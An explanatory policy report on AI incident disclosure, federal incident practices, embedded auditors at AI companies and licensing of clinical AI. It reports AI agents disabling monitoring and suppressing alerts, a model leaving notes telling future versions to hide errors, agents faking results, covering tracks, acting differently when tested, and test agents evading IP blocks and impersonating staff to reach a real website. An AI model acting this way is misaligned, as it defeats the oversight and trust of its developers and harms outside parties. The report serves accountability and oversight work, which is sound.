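In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) tested whether shareholders could learn about serious AI failures from a company's official filings. Using a public database of AI incidents compiled largely from news reports, they matched 307 incidents from 2019 to 2026 to 21 companies listed in the United States. They then searched the annual, quarterly and special reports that each company filed with the SEC in the 12 months after an incident.

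| What the filings contained | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A description of the incident itself | 4 |
| Only a resulting lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 |
| Only general warnings about that type of technology or harm | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

The companies therefore disclosed seven incidents, or 2.3%. The general warnings were often only loosely related to the incidents. Just 84 of the 278 covered both the type of technology and the type of harm. The researchers then read all the relevant filings in full for 40 randomly chosen undisclosed incidents and found no disclosure that their searches had missed.

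Alphabet and Meta accounted for more than half of the incidents, but excluding them hardly changed the result. Companies only have to disclose what would matter to a reasonable investor, and most of the incidents caused limited harm, so the figures don't show that any company broke the law. The incidents that companies disclosed in filings tended to have cost a lot of money or led to legal action. Zillow, a property company, reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for Cruise, its self-driving car business. Companies disclosed only 2 of the 42 most severe incidents, but there were too few disclosures to tell whether severity affected disclosure.

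A false police tip costs a large company almost nothing, so the company has little reason to mention it to shareholders. The study also left out private companies, which at the time included OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, but this evidence suggests that its future filings would be a poor substitute for incident reports.

### The American practices of October 2026

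On 16 October 2026, three federal agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, which describes ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training and testing AI agents. The agencies were NIST (which sets technical standards), the NSA (an intelligence agency) and CISA (which protects civilian computer networks).

On 29 September, President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, in their communications and in documents not governed by statute (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). The term doesn't mean that a system is smarter than people.

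The practices define an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take and that break the limits their operator set. An incident can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. The NSA (2026) press release uses a narrower description, referring to actions with "real-world impacts". A near miss is an event that didn't become an incident but carried an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one.

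Suppose a company asks an agent to test one program, and the agent uses a password it finds to open the payroll files. This could be a control incident even if no pay data leaves the company, or a near miss if a monitor stops the agent as it tries the password. If the agent opens the files because it read a web page where a hacker had hidden an instruction to do so, the practices treat the action as instructed. The action would then not count as the primary cause of a control incident, though the event could still be an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

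This exclusion makes sense because the two problems need different remedies. A company can filter out a hacker's instructions, but it may have to retrain an agent that breaks the rules on its own. At first, though, the company may not know which problem it has, and it would probably rather blame a hacker than its own model.

Evidence can settle what happened in an incident if the company keeps it. According to National Law Review, the practices call on companies to preserve the model, its test environment, records of the actions that safeguards blocked, and time-stamped logs that are hard to tamper with. OpenAI's records did not include times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times. OpenAI also did not copy the agents' messages until 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held them. METR thought it unlikely that agents had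 altered the messages, but could not rule it out.

Participants in a NIST workshop raised the concern that keeping all logs may mean storing customers' private information, according to MeriTalk. NIST plans further guidance on AI incidents but has set no deadlines.

The practices also ask companies to notify anyone whose systems an agent has compromised. After making any reports the law requires, companies can volunteer information about incidents and near misses to NIST and the NSA. National Law Review predicts that courts and others will use the practices to judge whether a company acted reasonably, which would give companies some reason to follow them.

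### The White House task force

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October to coordinate federal AI policy. After Anthropic's disclosures about the visa forms and the Philadelphia tip, the force said that notifying the government and repairing harm were mandatory. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* notes that the force specified no penalty for reporting late. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* adds that it did not state how companies' compliance would be checked.

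At its first formal meeting in mid-October, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report incidents. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the task force, said it was considering mandatory reporting (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026). Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, said the government would not just "wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work" (MeriTalk, *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). The task force had 120 days to make its recommendations, which set the deadline at about 1 February 2027.

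### What aviation had that AI lacks

GovAI, a research group on AI policy, made seven recommendations in September 2026. The table sets them beside the arrangements that made reporting useful in aviation:

| In aviation | In AI, late 2026 | GovAI's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Crews report near misses | American agencies invite such reports, but California doesn't require them | Require reports of near misses, and cover training, testing and internal use |
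| Pilots who report honest mistakes usually escape penalties | Some employees have protection, but companies have little | Try out safe harbours |
| NASA receives reports but cannot punish pilots | NIST cannot punish companies, but the White House force includes officials who can | None |
| Accident investigators can demand evidence | OpenAI invited its investigators and agreed their questions | Require independent investigations of serious cases, specify what data to keep, and make it easier to trace an agent to its source |
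| Warnings reach people who can fix the problem, and other crews | Developers fix their own systems and may not tell rivals | Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons |

The main gap in these recommendations concerns who receives the reports. One of the force's leaders is the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, and the commission can sue companies that mislead consumers. Clayton has called the government "the cop on the beat". In 1975, people in aviation distrusted the FAA's reporting programme because the FAA also enforced the rules, so NASA took over. NIST is more like NASA, but companies may worry about what happens to a report once other agencies have it.

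It would also be much harder to hide who made a report in AI than in aviation. NASA can conceal a pilot's identity by removing the pilot's name and airline because thousands of crews fly the same routes. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so a description of an unusual incident may be enough to identify the company. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, treat the anonymity of reporters as one of seven features to settle. It may be more realistic to promise confidentiality to individual employees than to their companies.

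AI incidents also vary more than flights do. The AI Incident Database includes a camera that mistook the words on a pedestrian's shirt for a number plate and a chatbot that allegedly influenced a teenager towards suicide. But incidents involving agents may have more in common. OpenAI researchers told METR that their models had been improvising unauthorised message boards since at least May 2026, and other companies' agents have done the same. A shared warning in May could have prompted every developer to look for them. It might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because people at OpenAI already knew about the behaviour. Similarly, the FAA already knew that pilots and controllers misunderstood each other before Flight 514 crashed.

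Developers have some ways to share warnings. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the companies that agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear how they were using the agreement. In 2025 the nonprofit MITRE opened a site for confidential reports, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, but the site was meant for reports of malicious acts, such as tampering with a model.

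Scientists have called for an international registry of AI incidents, and Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes a proposal for a national one. An international registry would be useful because an agent tested in one country can break into systems in another. But developers would still need a reason to report incidents that nobody else had noticed.

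### Candour and the California lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading the public about safety and creating a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes his office as calling the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from risky practices. California could therefore use general laws to pursue a company over an incident that SB 53 did not require the company to report.

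Bonta's complaint also cites OpenAI's own disclosures as evidence against the company. These include an October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press, and later OpenAI research which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. OpenAI responded that every major AI lab had identified the same problem, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports.

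Bonta would have had less to quote from a competitor that found the same fault and did not disclose it. Staying silent is also risky, because he accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency as well, and he could accuse another company of the same if its secrets came out later. According to Reuters, OpenAI had promised in September to lean towards disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain". It is too early to know whether the suit will make OpenAI or its competitors less open, but hospital staff who feared the consequences often did not report their mistakes.

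METR, an outside investigator, acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this had influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stood by its conclusions. National Law Review notes that the October practices don't mention legal privilege, which can keep a company's dealings with its lawyers out of court, and suggests that lawyers direct internal investigations where appropriate. Doing so may protect the company, but it makes other developers less likely to see the findings. The NTSB, by contrast, keeps companies' lawyers out of its investigations.

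A safe harbour, a legal promise not to penalise a report that meets certain conditions, could make it less risky for developers to report candidly. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting system, and suggests penalties for deliberately or negligently filing false reports. As in aviation, much depends on the scope of the protection. Full immunity would let a reckless developer escape responsibility by filing a report. A narrower rule could bar the use of the report as evidence but still let the state sue over anything it learned in another way.

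The narrower promise would not have protected OpenAI from a lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, because the victim had already made the intrusion public. It could have mattered for the agents that disabled monitoring, if OpenAI alone knew about them and had reported them in confidence. Other developers most need to hear about faults of this kind, which are also the easiest for a company to hide.

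Aviation's protection for people who report incidents is also meant mainly for the individual who made the mistake. A pilot who reports a misleading chart can keep her licence, but her report doesn't protect the people who published the chart. SB 53 protects some AI employees who raise concerns, but a system closer to NASA's would let an OpenAI engineer report a badly isolated test to an outside body in confidence, and California could still sue OpenAI for running it.

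## Independent auditors inside AI companies, 2026

At Peach Bottom, the General Electric engineers who worked beside the operators for months noticed misconduct that visiting inspectors had apparently missed. In 2026, AI companies began to let outside evaluators work in their offices in a similar way. They can use some internal systems and talk to some staff, so they can check claims that nobody could test from outside. But the company decides whom to invite and what to show them.

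### What a test from outside can show

Anyone with an account can test an AI model that a company has released. If a tester gets the model to explain how to grow a dangerous germ, she has shown, without relying on the company's word, that the model can do so and that its safeguards failed at least once. If the model refuses, she has learned much less, since someone else may get an answer by asking a cleverer question.

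Other risks may leave no trace in the released product. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in one of OpenAI's own tests, and an outsider questioning ChatGPT could not have discovered that the test environment leaked. OpenAI also found that during training its model GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes advising future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An evaluator would need the training records to see this. She would also need records of everyday use inside the company, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and she would need to talk to the staff, because only they can tell her which alarms they usually ignore.

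METR (2025) used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees to review the risk that Anthropic's models might commit sabotage. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, sometimes faking results or covering their tracks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR argued in its *June 2026 progress report*, written for its supporters, that repeating such company-wide assessments was much more promising than assessing one model on its release. That makes sense, because a company can use a model internally long before the public sees it.

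### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed that every audit of a frontier developer should make clear how far readers can rely on it. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ in how much the auditor sees and how much it takes on trust. Suppose a company claims that its monitoring software catches AI agents that break its rules. The levels might support conclusions like these:

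| Level | How the auditor works | What it could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company, mainly about one system | The monitor caught 95 of the 100 violations that the auditor staged |
| AAL-2 | Sees more internal information, takes less on the company's word and looks at the whole company | Records and interviews indicate that the monitor covers the main research teams and that staff follow up its alerts |
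| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted | The auditor searched the company's systems itself and found no agents running outside the monitor |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | The company is not hiding any unmonitored agents |

Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the best practice at the time and recommended it for frontier AI in general, with the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. Nobody yet knows how to audit at the two highest levels, so an auditor can still be misled by what a company leaves out, as the FAA was over the 737 MAX.

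Several of the paper's authors worked for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would gain from greater demand for audits. Their interest is a reason for someone else to decide how much auditing is enough, though it doesn't make the levels less useful.

### From the September pledges to the November agreements

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay proposing that AI companies bring outside evaluators into their laboratories, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would do the same and give the evaluators "employee-like access".

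Six days later, more than 100 researchers and leaders of evaluation groups signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on how to make such promises credible. They wanted evaluators to have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other outsiders. They also said that evaluators should have no other significant business with the company and that their pay should not depend on their findings. The signatories wanted evaluators to be able to speak directly to the board and publish their evidence after a short, limited redaction process. They wanted companies to invite several groups, let them disagree in public, and not retaliate against them for unflattering conclusions.

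GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published the same month, recommended starting with how companies monitor their own agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether models follow their developers' intentions. It called for continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every three months.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House agreeing to independent assessments. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it was voluntary and had no enforcement mechanism, as AI Central's blog post *Profitable Panic* points out.

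The companies then had to agree terms with the evaluators. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV, reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. But a trade secret may also be evidence of danger. If a company has found an unusual way to reward its models during training, for example, both its rivals and anyone trying to work out why the models cheat would want to know about it.

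Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. The METR employees could not see customers' data, legally privileged information or the details of how Anthropic builds its models. Anthropic could not veto METR's findings, but it could remove narrowly defined kinds of information. If METR disagreed with a removal, it could say so publicly without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

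### What OpenAI agreed with its four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, the day California sued it over the Hugging Face attack. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quote OpenAI's descriptions of the work:

| Assessor | Task | Access | Publication |
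|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | Two reports, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and test its monitoring | Samples of the model at different stages, with records of its training, tests and monitoring | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
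| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training, to find and fix faults | "Deep access" to models and systems | Mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |

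In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the company's software rewards the attempts that score well, so the model can learn to cheat if the scoring is badly designed. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, which matters because OpenAI may not know what to look for. METR's second task, testing the monitoring, was covered only by a preliminary agreement.

OpenAI calls these arrangements a first phase. Apollo's six-person team will stay for four months, and the first phase of METR's work is limited to one training run. Goodfire plans to publish findings as its collaboration continues.

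Apollo's terms with OpenAI restrict how its researchers can use what employees tell them. Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo researcher over lunch that her team switched off a monitor for a week. If OpenAI has not approved the engineer for such conversations, the researcher must involve OpenAI before discussing it properly with her. Even if OpenAI has approved her, Apollo cannot publish what she said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI has agreed not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

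### Was this what Altman had promised?

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio). She said that only two of them seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read employees' internal Slack messages. She thought interviews mattered because employees can point out what an evaluator has overlooked.

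Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that embedded auditing would work only if auditors really had employee-level access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. It adds that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October.

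OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and it expected to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

Narrow access can still be useful. In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research examined the software that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the ones that affected safeguards it was using. But the researchers had not checked the fixes, and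 the public got only a broad summary of their 61-page report and was not told what OpenAI had removed.

The November agreements therefore improve on earlier practice but fall well short of Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented them as honouring the White House accord and did not mention the pledge, which suggests the company may be judging itself by the weaker promise.

Anthropic has come closer to keeping its word. It encourages employees to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues who work on safety, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But it bars the team from seeing how its models are built, which falls short of the open letter's conditions. METR was the only evaluator with employee-level access when Anthropic announced it. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report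 and needs permission to publish. METR had published reviews of two sections of the same report by early November, according to its *Updates*. Reviewing a company's own account is a narrower job than examining the company. METR's new right to publish won't be tested until it finds something that Anthropic would rather keep quiet.

### Who chooses, who pays and who understands

After Enron, the most obvious danger is that an auditor will go easy on the company that pays it. METR avoids this by refusing payment for its evaluations, though its *Featured Research* acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free access to and use of their models. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it can risk displeasing a developer. Apollo Research bars staff from evaluating organisations in which they have a financial interest.

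Other evaluators have closer commercial ties. In September Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting company that helps businesses and governments use AI, as an embedded evaluator. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in expanding this kind of work. If Accenture also earns a lot from helping clients use Anthropic's models, it would fail the open letter's test of independence. Goodfire reportedly turned down an offer from OpenAI, which had considered buying it for more than $5 billion. The refusal is a good sign, but Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's task looks much like contract work.

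Even an evaluator that takes no money depends on the company to invite it back. In September, Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed in a personal capacity the open letter calling for access equal to that of highly privileged employees. Two months later, Transluce accepted access only to what OpenAI had approved. It may have reasonably judged that some access was better than none, but OpenAI could offer less because Transluce had no other way to get access.

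In Gujarat, researchers reduced this kind of dependence by assigning auditors to factories at random. Random assignment would help less in AI because so few groups can examine a frontier model, but someone other than the company could still choose the auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and a waiting period before people move between auditors and AI companies.

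Team size is a limit, as well as money. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams of examiners, who follow procedures established over decades. Bank examiners also work for the government, so a bank cannot ask them to leave.

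Team size matters because rare misbehaviour, like a drug's rare side effects, is easy to miss in a small sample. If one in 10,000 records from a training run shows a model trying to disable a monitor, evaluators would need to read about 30,000 randomly chosen records to have a 95% chance of seeing an attempt. A small team cannot read that many long records closely, so it has to use AI systems for much of the reading. METR did this when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. Its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said the systems it used were often misled by the rogue agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

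### When an evaluator's agents got out

In October 2026 Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI models, ran an experiment to see whether agents based on Google's Gemini 4 Argon would respect restrictions when given an impossible task. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* reports that 80 agents had to answer ten FrontierMath problems that did not exist. FrontierMath is a mathematics test made by the research group Epoch AI, and the agents could look for the answers on Epoch's real website.

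The agents went much further, hunting for administrators' passwords, trying to make the site's database run their commands and impersonating Epoch's staff. Epoch noticed the attempts. After hearing about the experiment, it agreed to let Trajectory Labs continue with a copy of the site on its own computers. The agents worked out that this was a copy, found the real site's IP address and went back to it. When Trajectory Labs blocked that address, they found another. Trajectory Labs then blocked all direct connections to Epoch, but one agent reached the site's public pages through another company's web-reading service.

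Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* counts three events and reports that the agents accessed no private data. Trajectory Labs learned something important about the model and told Google. But it had repeated OpenAI's mistake of letting agents under test reach somebody else's computers, even after the first event had shown what they would try. California's incident law would not have required Trajectory Labs to report any of this, because the law's duties apply to developers.

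Evaluators are also targets for attackers. In March 2026 thieves stole a key that METR used to run publicly available models, and spent a lot of its credit. In May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had accidentally left exposed. METR (2026) believes the attackers got no sensitive information, and treated both incidents as near misses. An embedded evaluator may hold the secrets of several competing companies, so a theft from it could do more damage than a theft from any one of them. METR also did an initial check for whether agents in its own evaluations had hacked outsiders, and found no evidence that they had.

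### The law on auditors

In 2002, after Enron's collapse, Congress set up an inspector for financial auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. This nonprofit would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want legal protection for auditors who do careful work in good faith.

California's AB 1405 provides for AI auditors to register with the state by 2029 and sets rules on their independence. SB 813 provides for the state to designate verification organisations, and the governor has ordered officials to speed up the work. Illinois requires annual audits from 2028, so a developer covered by its law will not be able to avoid scrutiny by ending a voluntary partnership.

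Registration lets the public see who the auditors are, and independence rules can limit their financial ties, but neither can ensure that an auditor knows enough to notice what a company has left out. Audits required by law can still be lax, as Enron's were. Timing may also be a problem, because Illinois's first audits could take place before California's register is complete, when few auditors have a record that anyone can check.

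A yearly audit may also be too slow for systems that change every few weeks. Brundage and colleagues propose periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, combined with automatic monitoring and a fresh review after a major release or incident. A finding would lapse once its assumptions no longer held. METR's continuing presence at Anthropic suits this approach better than an annual visit would, but it depends on the company's invitation, which Illinois's audits will not need.

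### The case for public testers

Public bodies are better placed than private evaluators to do the most sensitive tests. To judge whether a model could help someone design a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know which of the model's answers are right, and much of that knowledge is secret. A government laboratory can use it without sharing it with a private evaluator. A public body with the legal power to inspect also doesn't need the company's permission. The European Commission already has the power to test the most capable models itself or appoint experts to do so.

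Government testing could also ease companies' fear that evaluators' staff will take trade secrets to competitors, if the law punished officials who did so. But officials can change jobs too, and hackers have reason to target government computers. A government may also have its own interest in the models it tests, because its intelligence agencies may want to use one that is unusually good at breaking into computers, even though such a model is dangerous to the public.

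Brundage and colleagues warn against relying entirely on governments, which may lack the expertise and speed to keep up. The FAA's shortage of engineers shows the risk is real even in an industry governments have regulated for a century. A sensible division would give public bodies the tests that involve weapons and state secrets, and leave embedded evaluators to examine how a company trains and monitors its models. Public bodies would still need enough experts of their own to recheck some of the evaluators' work.

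## When the expert is an AI system, 2025 to 2026

Evaluators who work inside an AI company can question the people who built a model, but those people cannot fully explain why it gives a particular answer. Boeing's engineers knew how MCAS worked, so the FAA could have asked the right person and learned that it relied on a single sensor. No one at an AI developer understands a model that well, because the engineers write the software that trains it, and training then sets billions of numbers that nobody chose individually.

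Asking the model for its reasons does not solve the problem. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the answer while another worked out the last digit. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. The researchers could reconstruct only a fraction of the model's computation, and analyzing even a short question took them hours.

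Another Anthropic paper from 2025, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, describes slipping hints into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Doctors also invent tidy reasons for their hunches, but their colleagues have a fair idea of how those hunches go wrong.

### What a licence assumes about a person

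A medical licence lets a doctor practise based on examinations she may have passed decades ago. This makes sense if her skill changes slowly, if the examinations predict how she will treat patients, and if she would hate to lose the licence. All three assumptions are weaker for an AI system.

A company can change a model's behaviour overnight. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version began to flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, although some expert testers had felt something was slightly off. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after its release.

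Examination results can also be a poor guide to practice. Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. On their own, the AI models in the study named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who relied on their usual methods. Users of the models often left out important details or overlooked the right suggestion. Those models were old by 2026, and newer ones may ask better questions, but a written examination would not show whether they do.

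A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that, given one transcript from a test and one from real use, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. The same year, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI found that models were less likely to act covertly when they knew they were being tested. Doctors also behave better in front of an examiner, but they cannot keep that up through years of supervised training.

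Finally, a doctor who harms a patient may lose her income and reputation, but a model has neither. A regulator can threaten only the company, which may care less about one product than a doctor does about her career. A model would also repeat the same mistake in every clinic that used it, so it could harm more patients than one doctor with a bad habit. But the company could correct every copy at once, and an examiner could test the model on 10,000 cases in an afternoon.

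### The case for licensing clinical AI

In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) ask whether governments should license AI systems that help to diagnose and treat patients. The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks. A device has a stated purpose, such as finding suspicious spots on a lung scan, and the manufacturer can test it for that purpose. But a chatbot can answer almost any medical question, and may combine a model, training and software from three different companies.

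Under their proposal, summarised in Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, an AI system would pass examinations and then complete a supervised "residency" at approved health systems. Its licence would list what the system may do, for which patients and with how much supervision. The table compares the proposal with device approval and a pilot in Utah.

| | Medical device | Proposed licence | Utah's pilot |
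|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before wider use | Tests for a stated purpose | Examinations and a supervised residency | A safety plan, then doctors' agreement with the system's decisions |
| Changes | Major ones need a new review or a plan approved in advance | Annual retests, and a board that can demand corrections | Changes to the agreed plan need the state's written approval |
| Responsibility for harm | The manufacturer or the doctor, depending on the case | Supervising doctor and hospital, shifting to the developer as the system gains autonomy | The company, with a doctor's name on every prescription |

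The residency is the best part of the proposal, because it tests the system on real patients. The annual retest is weaker, because it would almost certainly have missed the flattering version of GPT-4o, which lasted only a few days.

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would let an AI system prescribe drugs without a doctor's approval if the state allowed it and the FDA had authorised the system. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* notes that most state laws are written on the assumption that prescribers are human, and that some state legislatures have instead acted to reserve professional licences for people.

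### Utah's prescription pilots

In January 2026 Utah announced that an AI system made by Doctronic could renew prescriptions. It covered about 190 common drugs for conditions such as asthma and diabetes, at $4 a renewal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The system asks about side effects, allergies and other drugs, then approves a renewal for up to 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

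Utah agreed not to enforce certain rules against Doctronic for a year, as long as the company kept to its safety plan, but it did not license the system. In the first phase, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, a doctor reviews renewals soon after the system issues them, and in the third, a doctor reviews only a random sample. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors would check just 10% in the second phase.

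In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which had learned of the pilot only after it began, called for its immediate suspension, arguing that every renewal requires a fresh clinical judgment. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that doctors were still checking every renewal and that the board's role was advisory. The doctors' checks answered the objection for the first phase but not for the later ones. The board has since formed a working group that discusses pilots with the state.

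The board's chairman, Alan Smith, speaking for himself, asked who would be liable if a renewal caused harm, according to Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that patients can still sue, that the company must carry insurance or set money aside, and that every prescription has a licensed doctor's name on it. It also says the licensing standards for responsible doctors are unchanged.

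That last claim is hard to reconcile with the contract. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all the parties signed, the state's licensing division promised not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that relied on the AI system, if she had no direct contact with the patient. The patient's bottle therefore carries the name of a doctor whose licence is not at risk for the decision.

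### What the first five months showed

Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two accepted the renewal in 97% of cases. The system passed the other 28% of requests to a doctor, and reviewers thought it had been too cautious in 31% of these, or about 9% of all requests.

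The 97% figure is flattering. A second doctor reviewed a case only when the first had doubts, so the second review could raise the score but never lower it. A second doctor would probably have questioned some of the cases the first approved. Both doctors also relied on the information the AI system had collected, so if it had failed to ask about a new symptom, neither would have known. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, although the state has since begun an independent evaluation.

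The company's application had cited a study by its own team in which the system's treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care visits. The 91% figure measures something slightly different, but it comes from renewals and is therefore a better guide to them.

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but no robust evidence of benefits yet. Each group of drugs can now move to the second phase after 250 renewals, if the state approves. By the rule used for drug trials, 250 renewals without serious harm would still be compatible with a serious harm rate of about 1.2%, so the first phase can catch frequent errors but not occasional dangerous ones.

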